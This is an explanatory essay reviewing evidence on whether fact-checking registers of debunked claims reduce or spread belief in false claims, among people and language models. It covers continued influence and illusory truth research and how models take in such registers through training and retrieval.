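# Whether public registers of debunked claims protect people and AI models from misinformation or spread it

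## Registers of debunked claims and the two predictions about them

A register of debunked claims is a public, lasting, searchable collection of claims judged false, each with a verdict and usually the evidence. Journalists run the best-known registers as fact-checking websites, and governments, health agencies and private companies run others. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people may have met it, which is hard to do without repeating the claim. People have long worried that a correction might lower belief in a falsehood but might also spread it to those who would otherwise have forgotten it or never heard it. This worry now extends to language models (AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots), which can be trained on registers and can also fetch pages from them while answering a question.

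David and Barbara Mikkelson started Snopes in 1994 as a site about urban legends. FactCheck.org started in December 2003 at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania and mostly checks statements by American politicians. The St. Petersburg Times founded PolitiFact in 2007, and the Poynter Institute has operated it since 2018. PolitiFact's editor-in-chief calls it the largest political fact-checking operation in the United States (Sanders, 2026, *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*). Britain has Full Fact, a registered charity. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025, and only 10 started.

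Some of the claims in these archives are true. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". Of the 1,336 checks tallied on its *Public Health* page, 767 received one of the two lowest ratings and 76 were rated "True". Someone who knows only that PolitiFact has checked a claim therefore can't tell how it was rated.

Official myth-and-fact pages tend to be narrower. FEMA's *Common Disaster-Related Rumors*, from the US disaster agency, lets readers filter by type of question or by keyword. CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, which the US cybersecurity agency maintained for the 2024 election, put a true statement first under the label "Reality", then the rumor, then an explanation and a list of sources. CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023) recommends the format to state and local officials and to companies, but cautions them to address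 only subjects in which they have expertise. The World Health Organization's COVID-19 "myth busters" could be as short as one sentence. One of them, reposted by the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus (UNFICYP) in *WHO Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) advice for the public* (2020), is that exposure to the sun or to temperatures above 25°C "DOES NOT prevent" the disease, with only the word "not" to mark the claim as false.

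A persuasive page does good only where its verdict is correct, and official verdicts can also change for the worse. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote a vaccine safety page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. The researchers interviewed in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* protested the change.

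NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, publishes trackers on particular subjects, such as its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*. It also licenses a database to technology companies, governments and researchers, though this is a register only in a loose sense because it isn't public. According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, analysts add a claim to the database only if credible evidence shows it to be clearly false, and several layers of editors review the write-up. Analysts then attach dozens of data points, including the addresses of pages that carry the claim, snippets of its wording, keywords and hashtags, and its origin and start date. Each entry contains a lot of the false claim's own text because software needs it to recognise the claim elsewhere.

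### Inside an entry

An entry in a register consists of a claim, a verdict, an explanation and sources. Full Fact's *Margarine isn’t ‘one molecule away’ from plastic* is a good example, with separate verdicts on two claims. The first claim is that margarine is one molecule away from plastic, and the verdict is that this isn't true. The second is that margarine shares 27 ingredients with paint, and the verdict is that there is no evidence for this and that the ingredients are very different.

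Full Fact concedes that the fatty acids in margarine, like plastics, consist largely of hydrogen and carbon. But plastics are polymers, very long chains of repeating units, whereas margarine is a mixture of fats or oils with water and other ingredients. Paint consists of pigments, solvents, resins and additives, and many margarines have fewer than 27 ingredients, so they can't share 27 with paint. Full Fact quotes the website Science-Based Medicine and a much longer entry on the same claim, Science Feedback's *Margarine and plastic are chemically unrelated substances, contrary to persistent online claim*. It also cites several paint manufacturers.

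Full Fact's page uses the phrase "one molecule away" three times. The headline and the first sentence of the explanation both negate it. The claim line gives the claim without a negation, as a believer would write it, and the correction comes only on the line below.

Other registers carry the claim too. Duke's (2019) entry for Lead Stories, *Fake News*, puts both halves of the claim in its headline, with "NOT" in capitals. Africa Check's *Margarine isn't one molecule away from plastic* quotes Snopes and uses the sentence about polymers that Full Fact took from Science-Based Medicine. Because registers borrow from one another, agreement between five of them is weaker evidence than five independent checks.

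None of this has stopped the claim from spreading. It has circulated since at least 2003, and Science Feedback reports that in November 2024, five years after Duke's entry, a single Facebook post of it was shared more than 60,000 times. In its annual review for 2025, Full Fact calls recurring claims "zombie" claims. The 60,000 shares are weak evidence against registers, though, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the registers.

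### Protection or spread

The protection prediction is that entries lower belief in the claims they list. Readers learn the verdict and the reason for it, change their minds, and have an answer ready when they next see the claim. CISA described this kind of preparation when it wrote that its election page should help voters "build resilience" against disinformation. Registers may also protect people who never read them, by prompting sources to correct the claim. After Full Fact investigated a claim that the UK has the world's 12th largest "female health gap", those that issued corrections included the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government and two leading medical journals.

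The spread prediction is based partly on repetition, because familiar statements tend to feel truer. A reader may remember that margarine had something to do with plastic long after forgetting the verdict. Psychologists use the term "familiarity backfire" for cases where a correction increases belief in a claim by making it more familiar. A fact-check can also bring a rumor that a few thousand people have seen to a larger audience, some of whom will read only the headline or distrust the fact-checker.

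Both predictions could be right at once, for different users of the same entry:

- A believer accepts the claim already. There is plenty of belief for the entry to reduce, but the believer may also have reasons, or loyalties, for holding on to it.
- A doubter has heard the claim and isn't sure. Doubters may well look up the register on purpose, and an answer is what they came for.
- Someone new to the claim has little or no belief to lose. The entry might prepare this person for meeting the claim later. But if that meeting was never going to happen, the preparation is worth nothing and only the risk is left.
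- A machine may be a language model, or software that matches social media posts against listed claims. It has no political identity to defend. It can still process the claim without the verdict, and its output may reach a great many people who never see the entry.

Whether an entry does more good than harm depends on who reads it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry lowers belief by 3 points on a ten-point scale in each of 100 believers and raises it by 0.2 points in each of 900 newcomers. Belief falls by 300 points in total and rises by 180, so the entry does more good than harm. With 2,000 newcomers, the rise would be 400 points and the entry would do more harm than good. An experiment on believers alone therefore can't determine the overall effect.

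### Measuring a change in belief

The simplest measure is a rating scale on which participants mark how true they think a statement is, say from 0 to 10. Ratings are easy to collect and compare, but people who have just read a correction can guess which answer the experimenter wants.

Inference questions are less direct. The researcher asks something the claim would help to answer, such as why a parent might stop buying margarine, and counts the replies that mention plastic. A person can rate a claim as false and still reason from it a minute later, which a rating scale would miss. Later behaviour, such as sharing a post or getting a vaccine, is closest to what people ultimately care about, but it is the most expensive to observe and depends on much besides belief.

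All of these measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, three groups might rate their belief in the margarine claim from 0 to 10. The average might be 3 among people who first see the claim in the questionnaire, 6 among people who have already read it without a correction, and 4 among people who have read it and then a correction. The correction succeeds if the baseline is belief before the correction, which was two points higher, but fails if the baseline is belief among people who had never seen the claim, which was one point lower. A defender and a critic of registers could therefore both cite this experiment accurately. The remaining point comes from the original claim, whose effect the correction only partly reversed, so it would be wrong to call it a backfire.

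A register entry delivers a claim and its correction together, so researchers should compare newcomers who read the entry with people who have never seen the claim. They cannot ask newcomers to rate the claim beforehand, because the question would itself introduce it. They need a separate group that first sees the claim in the final questionnaire. The delay before that questionnaire also matters, because a correction that works after five minutes may have worn off after a month.

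Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the margarine example is 2.5 points, the correction has an effect of (6 − 4) / 2.5 = 0.8. With bell-shaped ratings, about 79% of the corrected group would fall below the average of the uncorrected group. Interpreting d requires knowing which two groups it compares, since comparing the corrected group with the people who never saw the claim gives (4 − 3) / 2.5 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this imaginary correction has a large effect but leaves a small-to-medium gap between the corrected group and the people who never saw the claim.

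### How a language model takes in a register

A language model acquires most of its information through training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Over trillions of tokens, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable in that context. Training on Full Fact's page therefore leaves many tiny adjustments in the model, not a copy of the page that it can reopen. Some of these adjustments make the sentence "Margarine is one molecule away from plastic" more probable, and some make a denial more probable after it. Experiments can test how firmly the claim and the denial stay connected. Developers can later fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller,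 chosen set of texts. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so register entries written later have almost no effect on its parameters.

The other route is retrieval, which can supply entries published after the model's training cutoff. A search program looks through the web or a database, selects passages that seem relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model produces its answer from this combined text, without any change to its parameters. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints* offers the company's data for this purpose, under the technical name retrieval-augmented generation. The input can then include the exact wording of the verdict. But the search has to find the entry first, and many systems split long pages into chunks and fetch only some of them, so the claim may arrive without its verdict.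 Some fact-checkers add ClaimReview markup, which labels the claim and the verdict so that software can identify both. Even with the whole entry in its input, a model may produce an answer that follows other retrieved pages or patterns from its training instead.

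## How far a correction changes belief and how long it lasts

The prediction that registers protect people depends on readers accepting and remembering the verdicts. Psychologists have tested this in people since the 1980s. Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim, but people often keep using the claim in their reasoning after reading and understanding the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Belief in the claim also partly returns within weeks.

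### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments on continued influence use an invented story about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan adapted it for a series of experiments. Later researchers usually cite a 1994 journal article for that series. Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) describes an experiment in which 64 students read 13 short reports on the fire investigation. The fifth report mentioned cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders in a storage closet. In a later report, a police investigator said the closet had been empty. Some students read this correction in the next report, and others only in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

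The students then wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. Next, they answered ten questions that called for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurance claim might be refused. Those who had read the correction straight away gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. Those who had read it late gave 3.5, and the control group gave 1.3. Yet everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction.

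The immediate group most resembles readers of a register, because a register entry also gives the verdict right after the claim. These students had almost no time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas before learning that neither was there. Johnson and Seifert therefore argued that people can return to a discredited report after its correction, as they read further or answer questions.

The 1992 experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction, so it can't show how much difference the correction made. Johnson and Seifert included such a group in an experiment with 61 students, reported in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993). Students who read no correction made an average of 3.9 inferences consistent with the paint and gas, compared with 3.4 for those who read one, a difference small enough to be chance. But when asked directly what was responsible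 for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas, so the influence showed mainly in the inference questions.

### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares psychologists' two main explanations for the effect. According to the gap explanation, readers build a mental model of what caused what in an event. The correction removes the paint and gas from this model, which leaves the toxic fumes and explosions with no cause. People then fall back on the discredited cause because they have no other. If this is right, the effect should be strongest for claims that explain something. Remembering the correction wouldn't be enough to prevent it, and a correction should work much better when it supplies a new cause.

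According to the retrieval explanation, people store both a claim and its correction in memory but retrieve only the claim. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* lists several ways this can happen. People may confuse which source said what, or may never have linked the correction firmly to the claim. The claim may also come to mind automatically, without the label "false". This explanation predicts that the claim's influence will grow as memory of the correction fades and will be greater in people with poorer recollection. Even isolated claims that explain nothing should continue to influence people after being corrected.

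Johnson and Seifert's 1993 paper includes a good test of the gap explanation. Eighty-one students read versions of the fire story. After the correction, some of them read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags, a sign of arson.

| Average per student | Paint and gas, no correction | Correction only | Correction and arson evidence | Arson evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
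| Inferences that fit arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of paint and gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The bare denial did almost nothing to reduce inferences from the paint and gas, while giving a new cause brought them about three quarters of the way down to the level of students who had never read about the paint and gas. Better memory for the correction can't explain the difference, since only 75% of the students given the arson evidence recalled it, against 95% of those given the bare denial. In the 1993 experiment with 61 students, another group read that a store across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this but made only 1.1 inferences from it on average, so remembering the idea was not enough to make students use it to explain the fire.

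The bottom row of the table gives less support to the gap explanation. Students who had an alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others, without adding that the report was wrong. Gaps and forgetting probably both play a part, to different degrees for different claims. The claim that margarine resembles plastic doesn't explain anything people need explained, so forgetting is likely to be the bigger problem there. The claim that vaccines cause autism offers parents a cause, and an entry that only denies it leaves them without one.

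Some people who seem to be still influenced by a corrected claim remember the correction but don't believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky that used a story about a minibus accident. Over 40% of the participants who remembered the correction did not accept it, and they relied on the original claim about as much as people who had never received a correction.

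### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, differ widely on how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined experiments with 6,878 participants and found that corrections had a large effect (a Cohen's d between 1.14 and 1.33), but that much of the misinformation's influence remained (d between 0.75 and 1.06). *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found much less remaining influence, with a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. In that analysis, more influence remained when people had met the claim several times before the correction, when the claim came from a credible source, and when the correction came late.

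Averages for particular subjects are mostly smaller than those in *Debunking*. For political beliefs, *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues, reports an average effect of 0.29 for fact-checks. The effect was weaker for checks that used "truth scales", such as PolitiFact's six ratings, and for checks that refuted only part of a claim. It also shrank towards zero as the experiments more closely resembled how people see fact-checks in daily life. For belief in conspiracy theories, PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports an average effect of 0.16 from Stasielowicz's meta-analysis of many kinds of intervention.

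For two years, people quoted an average effect close to zero for corrections of false scientific claims. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were "on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from pooling two different kinds of comparison.

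The two kinds differ in their baseline. When the baseline was people who had read only the claim, Chan and Albarracin recorded a successful correction as a positive number. When it was people who had never read the claim, they recorded any remaining influence as a negative number. They then averaged the two. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. In the imaginary margarine experiment, the correction had an effect of 0.8 and left a gap of 0.4, so the same method would give (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2, even though the correction removed two of the three points that the claim had added.

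When Simmons separated the two comparisons in the same data, the correction effect was 0.48 and the remaining influence was 0.39. Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to a critique by Butler and colleagues, give 0.39 for the correction effect and write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. They use "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief altogether, so for them a zero means that the correction effect and the remaining influence are equal. They also defend pooling the two comparisons on the grounds that only 28% of the experiments allowed both.

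Their other defence concerns publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish some results and not others. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from the correction data, and studies in which little influence remained seemed to be missing from the data on remaining influence. The pooled data looked more balanced, but combining two sets of results that lean in opposite directions will have that effect even though each set is still biased. Because of the missing studies, the true correction effect is probably somewhat below 0.39, and the remaining influence is probably overstated too.

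The averages differ partly because of the choice of comparison, but the topic and the spread of answers also matter. Someone who reads about an invented fire has no other information about it, so the false report can change their answers enormously, leaving a lot for the correction to undo. In *Debunking*, the misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08. People usually already have some opinion about vaccines or food, so a single text changes their answers less in either direction. A wider spread of answers also makes the effect smaller. The two-point drop in the margarine example would be an effect of only 0.5 if the standard deviation were 4 points.

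Registers mostly deal with claims that are already in circulation, so the effect sizes for politics and science, roughly 0.3 to 0.5, are a better guide than those above 1. If belief ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who read the correction would believe the claim less than the average person who didn't. This is a moderate benefit, measured among people whom an experimenter had asked to read the text.

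Much of this research comes from the United States, but Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites their work as evidence that fact-checks are effective across cultures. Overall, it concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

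### How the effect fades

Most experiments measure belief within minutes of the correction, but Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) also tested longer delays in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*. They asked 93 students to rate their belief in 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. After each rating, they told the student whether the statement was true, either with a bare label or with three or four sentences of explanation. The students rated everything again immediately, half an hour later or a week later.

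Belief in the myths started at about 6 and fell sharply after the corrections. It was still low half an hour later but had partly recovered after a week. Belief in the facts stayed high throughout. Detailed explanations kept belief in the myths down longer than bare labels did, which is encouraging for registers that explain their verdicts.

A second experiment, with 109 people aged 50 to 87, added a three-week delay. Belief in the myths returned more strongly among people aged 65 and over than among those aged 50 to 64, and detailed explanations helped the older group no more than labels alone. Belief in the facts also fell between the first and third weeks.

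Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky write that retractions seem to have an "expiration date". They think this is partly because a claim still feels familiar after people forget that it was retracted. When a claim is confirmed as true, familiarity and memory of the verdict both lead people to believe it, so it matters less which one lasts.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed 612 Americans for a month and measured memory and belief separately. Participants rated 16 false and 16 true statements, and about two thirds of them then read a short explanation of each. The others only repeated their ratings, which showed how much answers drift without any correction. To measure how much of a correction's effect had disappeared, the researchers used an index:

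b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is belief before the correction, i is belief immediately after it, and d is belief after the delay. Suppose someone's belief falls from 6 to 2 and is back up to 4 a month later. Then b = (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the correction's effect has gone. A value of 1 means belief is back where it started, and only a value above 1 means the person believes the claim more than before the correction.

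A partial return to the old belief therefore isn't a backfire. The person in the example believes the claim twice as strongly as right after the correction, and a graph that began at that point would look alarming, but their belief is still two points below its starting level. Researchers have sometimes used "backfire" for any case in which people later misremember a myth as a fact. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky object to this and reserve the word for belief that rises above its level before the correction, or above the level of people who received no correction. By that standard, neither of their experiments produced a backfire on average, even after three weeks.

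In the month-long study, 78% of participants had an index between 0 and 1, meaning their belief in the false statements after a month was between its level right after the correction and its starting level. About 12% believed the statements even less than right after the correction, and about 10% believed them more than at the start, though ordinary fluctuation in answers would put some people in that last group. On a set of eight false and eight true statements with comparable starting points, about half of the correction's effect had disappeared after a month (an index of 0.49), as had more than a third of the effect of confirming facts (0.37). The difference was not statistically significant. The contrast between myths and facts in the 2017 experiments therefore probably came largely from their different starting points, which weakens the case that familiarity makes corrections especially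 likely to fade.

Belief in the false statements returned mostly because participants forgot the corrections. They believed 12% of the statements right after the corrections and 27% a month later. The share they believed while thinking the researchers had called the statement true rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. The share they believed while correctly remembering the verdict "false" hardly changed, from 7.0% to 6.2%, so participants hadn't become less convinced by the corrections they remembered.

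Participants who had forgotten the verdict might have guessed it from what they now believed, though, so weak memory could partly be a result of belief. But of the participants who misremembered a statement as true, 78% had correctly labelled it false a month earlier, so they had known the verdict and forgotten it. In a separate experiment with news headlines, reported in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the corrections that reduced false beliefs for longest were also the ones people were better at recognising later as corrections.

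The effects of corrections probably fade more outside the laboratory. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had participants rate how surprising each correction was to ensure that they read it, but someone skimming a fact-check on a phone doesn't have to do this. Still, some corrections last reasonably well. In *Debriefing works*, researchers had shown people fabricated news stories and then told them the stories were fabricated. The stories' average truthfulness rating fell from 28.9 in the original study to 20.6 at follow-up.

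Both the 2017 and the 2022 papers recommend repeating the correction to counter forgetting. A register has an advantage here over a single news article or broadcast, because the entry is still available when the reader meets the claim again. But the reader has to look it up again, and a person who now misremembers the verdict as "true" may see no reason to.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

Even a correction that lasts may not change what people do. An attitude usually rests on several beliefs and on some things that aren't beliefs. Suppose that each point of belief in the margarine claim lowers someone's liking for margarine by 0.3 points. A correction that lowers belief by two points would then raise liking by only 0.6 points, and whether the person buys margarine also depends on its price and on habit. So the correction could reduce belief as intended without visibly changing sales.

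Researchers have measured how corrections affect attitudes, intentions and behaviour much less often than how they affect belief. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) argues that the field focuses too much on whether people rate misinformation as accurate and too little on these other effects. One of the few direct comparisons is *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 5,650 participants on how companies respond to false claims about themselves. It found that the responses lowered belief in the false claims by 0.24 and improved attitudes and intentions towards the companies by 0.19. The effect on belief was slightly larger, as expected, but with so few studies the true difference could easily be zero. The responses had a larger effect, 0.44, on belief in the company's own statement, so people seem to accept a correction more readily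 than they give up the false claim.

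## Why repeated claims seem truer

Every register entry repeats the claim it corrects, and people tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is the main reason to think registers might spread the claims they list. The effect is well documented, but it is smaller for news headlines than for trivia. Telling people clearly that a claim is false can also cancel or reverse it.

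### The original experiment and the average effect

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students lists of 60 statements and had them rate how sure they felt that each one was true or false. The subjects included politics, sports and the arts. All the statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know the answers. One false statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The students rated a list three times, two weeks apart. Each list contained the same 20 statements and 40 that appeared only once. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed level. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

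The size of the effect depends on whether researchers compare a repeated statement's rating with its own first rating or with ratings of new statements in the same session. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and found a larger effect in comparisons with new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives those earlier averages as 0.53 against new statements and 0.39 against first ratings. Its own meta-analysis, of 182 studies with 31,184 participants, found an average of 0.37 using only comparisons with new statements. These are the closest to comparing people who have read a register entry with people who have never seen the claim.

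That average already includes a correction for publication bias, which was needed because an earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a significant result. Most of the studies were not preregistered, and almost all came from Europe and North America.

The repetition effect of 0.37 is somewhat larger than the average of 0.29 Walter and colleagues report for fact-checks of political claims, but this doesn't show that the repetition in an entry outweighs the correction. Most of the 0.37 comes from statements chosen because people know little about them, and in most of the experiments nobody told the participants which statements were false. The average was only 0.17 for items that looked like news headlines on social media, which are closer to what registers list.

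### Ease of reading or links in memory

The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. Relying on it is often reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) points out that people look for sources they can trust, so a statement they have met before may well be more likely to be true than a new one. The habit misleads them when the repetition comes from an advertiser, or from a fact-checker who quotes a claim to reject it.

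According to a newer explanation, the referential theory, people judge a repeated sentence true because the concepts it refers to fit together better in memory. Memory holds concepts such as margarine, plastic and molecule as points in a network. Reading that margarine is one molecule away from plastic activates these points and strengthens the links between them, so the parts of the sentence fit together better when people read it again. A better fit also makes the sentence easier to process, so the two explanations could both be right, and experiments that only repeat sentences can't separate the two effects.

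One way to separate these explanations is to make a sentence easier to read without repeating it. Reber and Schwarz did this by printing some statements in black on white and others in yellow on white, as described in *Processing of veracity cues* (2025). Participants judged the black statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true, but did not do so for the yellow ones. The colour of the print adds no links between concepts, so this result favours fluency. However, later experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026).

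Another way to compare the two explanations is to repeat the concepts but change how they are connected. Someone who has read that margarine resembles plastic might next read that margarine keeps well in a plastic tub. The repeated words should be easier to process, which could make the new sentence seem truer, but the old links don't support its meaning. Udry and Barber argue that repetition doesn't make sentences like this seem truer, because the meaning has to stay the same for the effect to occur. Paraphrases that keep the meaning do seem truer, but both explanations predict this if fluency includes the ease of grasping an idea. Ye and colleagues write that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

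If the referential theory is right, denying a claim could make it seem truer, because the denial brings together the same concepts. "Margarine isn't one molecule away from plastic" still links margarine with plastic. But Ye and colleagues suggest that when people take in a statement as false, the links they form may later make it seem less true.

Repetition may change what people believe, or only how a sentence feels while they rate it. If it changes beliefs, it should also make the sentence's implications seem truer, because people draw conclusions from what they believe. Ease of reading alone shouldn't have that effect. *Illusory implications* (2025) concludes that incidental exposure to an idea can create beliefs. If so, repetition could also affect the kind of inferences that the warehouse fire experiments measured.

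### When people know better

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. The effect appeared even in people who could correctly name the kilt. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

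They compared two models of how people reach an answer. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, a statement that feels easy may get the answer "true" before people consult their knowledge at all. Let K be the probability of retrieving the right answer, F the probability of relying on fluency, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

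Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0.8 and G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. In both models, people accept 10% of false statements when these are new. After repetition, they accept 12% if knowledge comes first and 28% if fluency does. Discernment, measured as the gap between the shares of true and false statements that people accept, stays at 80 percentage points in the knowledge-first model but falls to 64 in the fluency-first model.

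The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data well, but the knowledge-first model did not. Schmidt and Heck retested both in three experiments that varied the proportion of true statements. Their results also suggest that repetition reduces discernment. But the knowledge-first model remains possible if people's knowledge differs between true and false statements. Schmidt and Heck caution that the fluency parameter F may reflect familiarity or other products of repetition as well as fluency.

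Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who know it is false or firmly disagree with it. It made climate-sceptical claims seem truer to people who endorse climate science, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024). The evidence on absurd claims is less consistent. Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably made extremely implausible statements seem truer, but Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which it had this effect on highly implausible ones.

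### False headlines

In 2018, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to share some news headlines, and later had them judge the accuracy of those headlines and new ones. Seeing a false headline just once before made it seem more accurate. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* notes that this happened even with headlines flagged as disputed by fact-checkers.

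The wording of a fact-check label matters, although people often cite this result against such labels. Ye and colleagues report that labelling a claim "disputed" had little impact on the effect, whereas more explicit labels such as "false" eliminated it. "Disputed" means only that somebody disagrees. Most verdicts in registers are more definite, although Full Fact's verdict on margarine and paint, "there is no evidence for this", leaves some room for doubt.

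A claim can seem truer without changing what people plan to do. In a COVID-19 study, *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022), people who saw invented anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 among people who saw them once (d = 0.33). The two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated. In another study, Effron and Raj found that people thought it less wrong to share headlines labelled false after seeing them up to four times, even when they didn't believe them.

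### How the effect grows and fades

Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Perceived truth kept rising, but by smaller amounts each time. The second encounter added the most, as in a 1977 study where the first repetition raised ratings by 0.4 points and the next by 0.1. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of encounters added about the same amount, whether from one to two or from ten to twenty.

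On such a curve, the repetition in an entry matters most for people new to the claim. Someone who first reads the margarine claim on Full Fact's page meets it for the second time when a friend shares it, so the claim gets the full boost of a first repetition. For someone who had already met the claim 20 times, the entry makes the friend's post the 22nd encounter instead of the 21st, which adds only about 7% as much. Believers have often heard a claim many times, so an entry can add little familiarity for them, while the verdict may be new. But these experiments repeated statements without verdicts, so the curve doesn't include the effect of an entry's verdict.

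The effect of repetition also fades, though it can last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Overall, repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. Repeated statements had an advantage at every interval, but it shrank as the delay grew. A claim that someone read once in a register and never saw again would therefore lose most of its advantage, even if the reader forgot the verdict.

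### What weakens the effect

Repetition has less effect on people who judge a statement's accuracy when they first read it. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, which extends this idea to headlines, describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which some participants first rated how interesting statements were and others rated how truthful they were. Later, only those who had rated interest found the repeated statements truer. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect of repetition was 0.10 after an initial truth judgment, 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after passive reading or listening. One explanation they consider is that judging truth prompts people to use what they know. The protection may disappear after about two days.

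People who look up a claim in a register are already asking whether it's true, so they resemble the participants who judged truth. Someone who scrolls past a fact-check's headline is closer to a passive reader. Keeping people busy with another task can also reduce the effect, according to *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024), so passive reading involves more than paying too little attention.

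General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis. Information about a particular statement mattered much more:

| What participants learned about the statement | Average effect of repetition | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 287 |
| That it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| That it was false (all methods) | −0.18 | 40 |
| Label only | 0.04 | 5 |
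| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

A negative number means that people found repeated statements less true than new ones. The meta-analysis left out experiments that showed such information again at the final judgment, so participants had to rely on memory. Readers are in the same position when they meet a claim elsewhere after closing its entry. For them, these results suggest that an entry is more likely to protect against the claim than to spread it, especially if the entry does more than attach a label.

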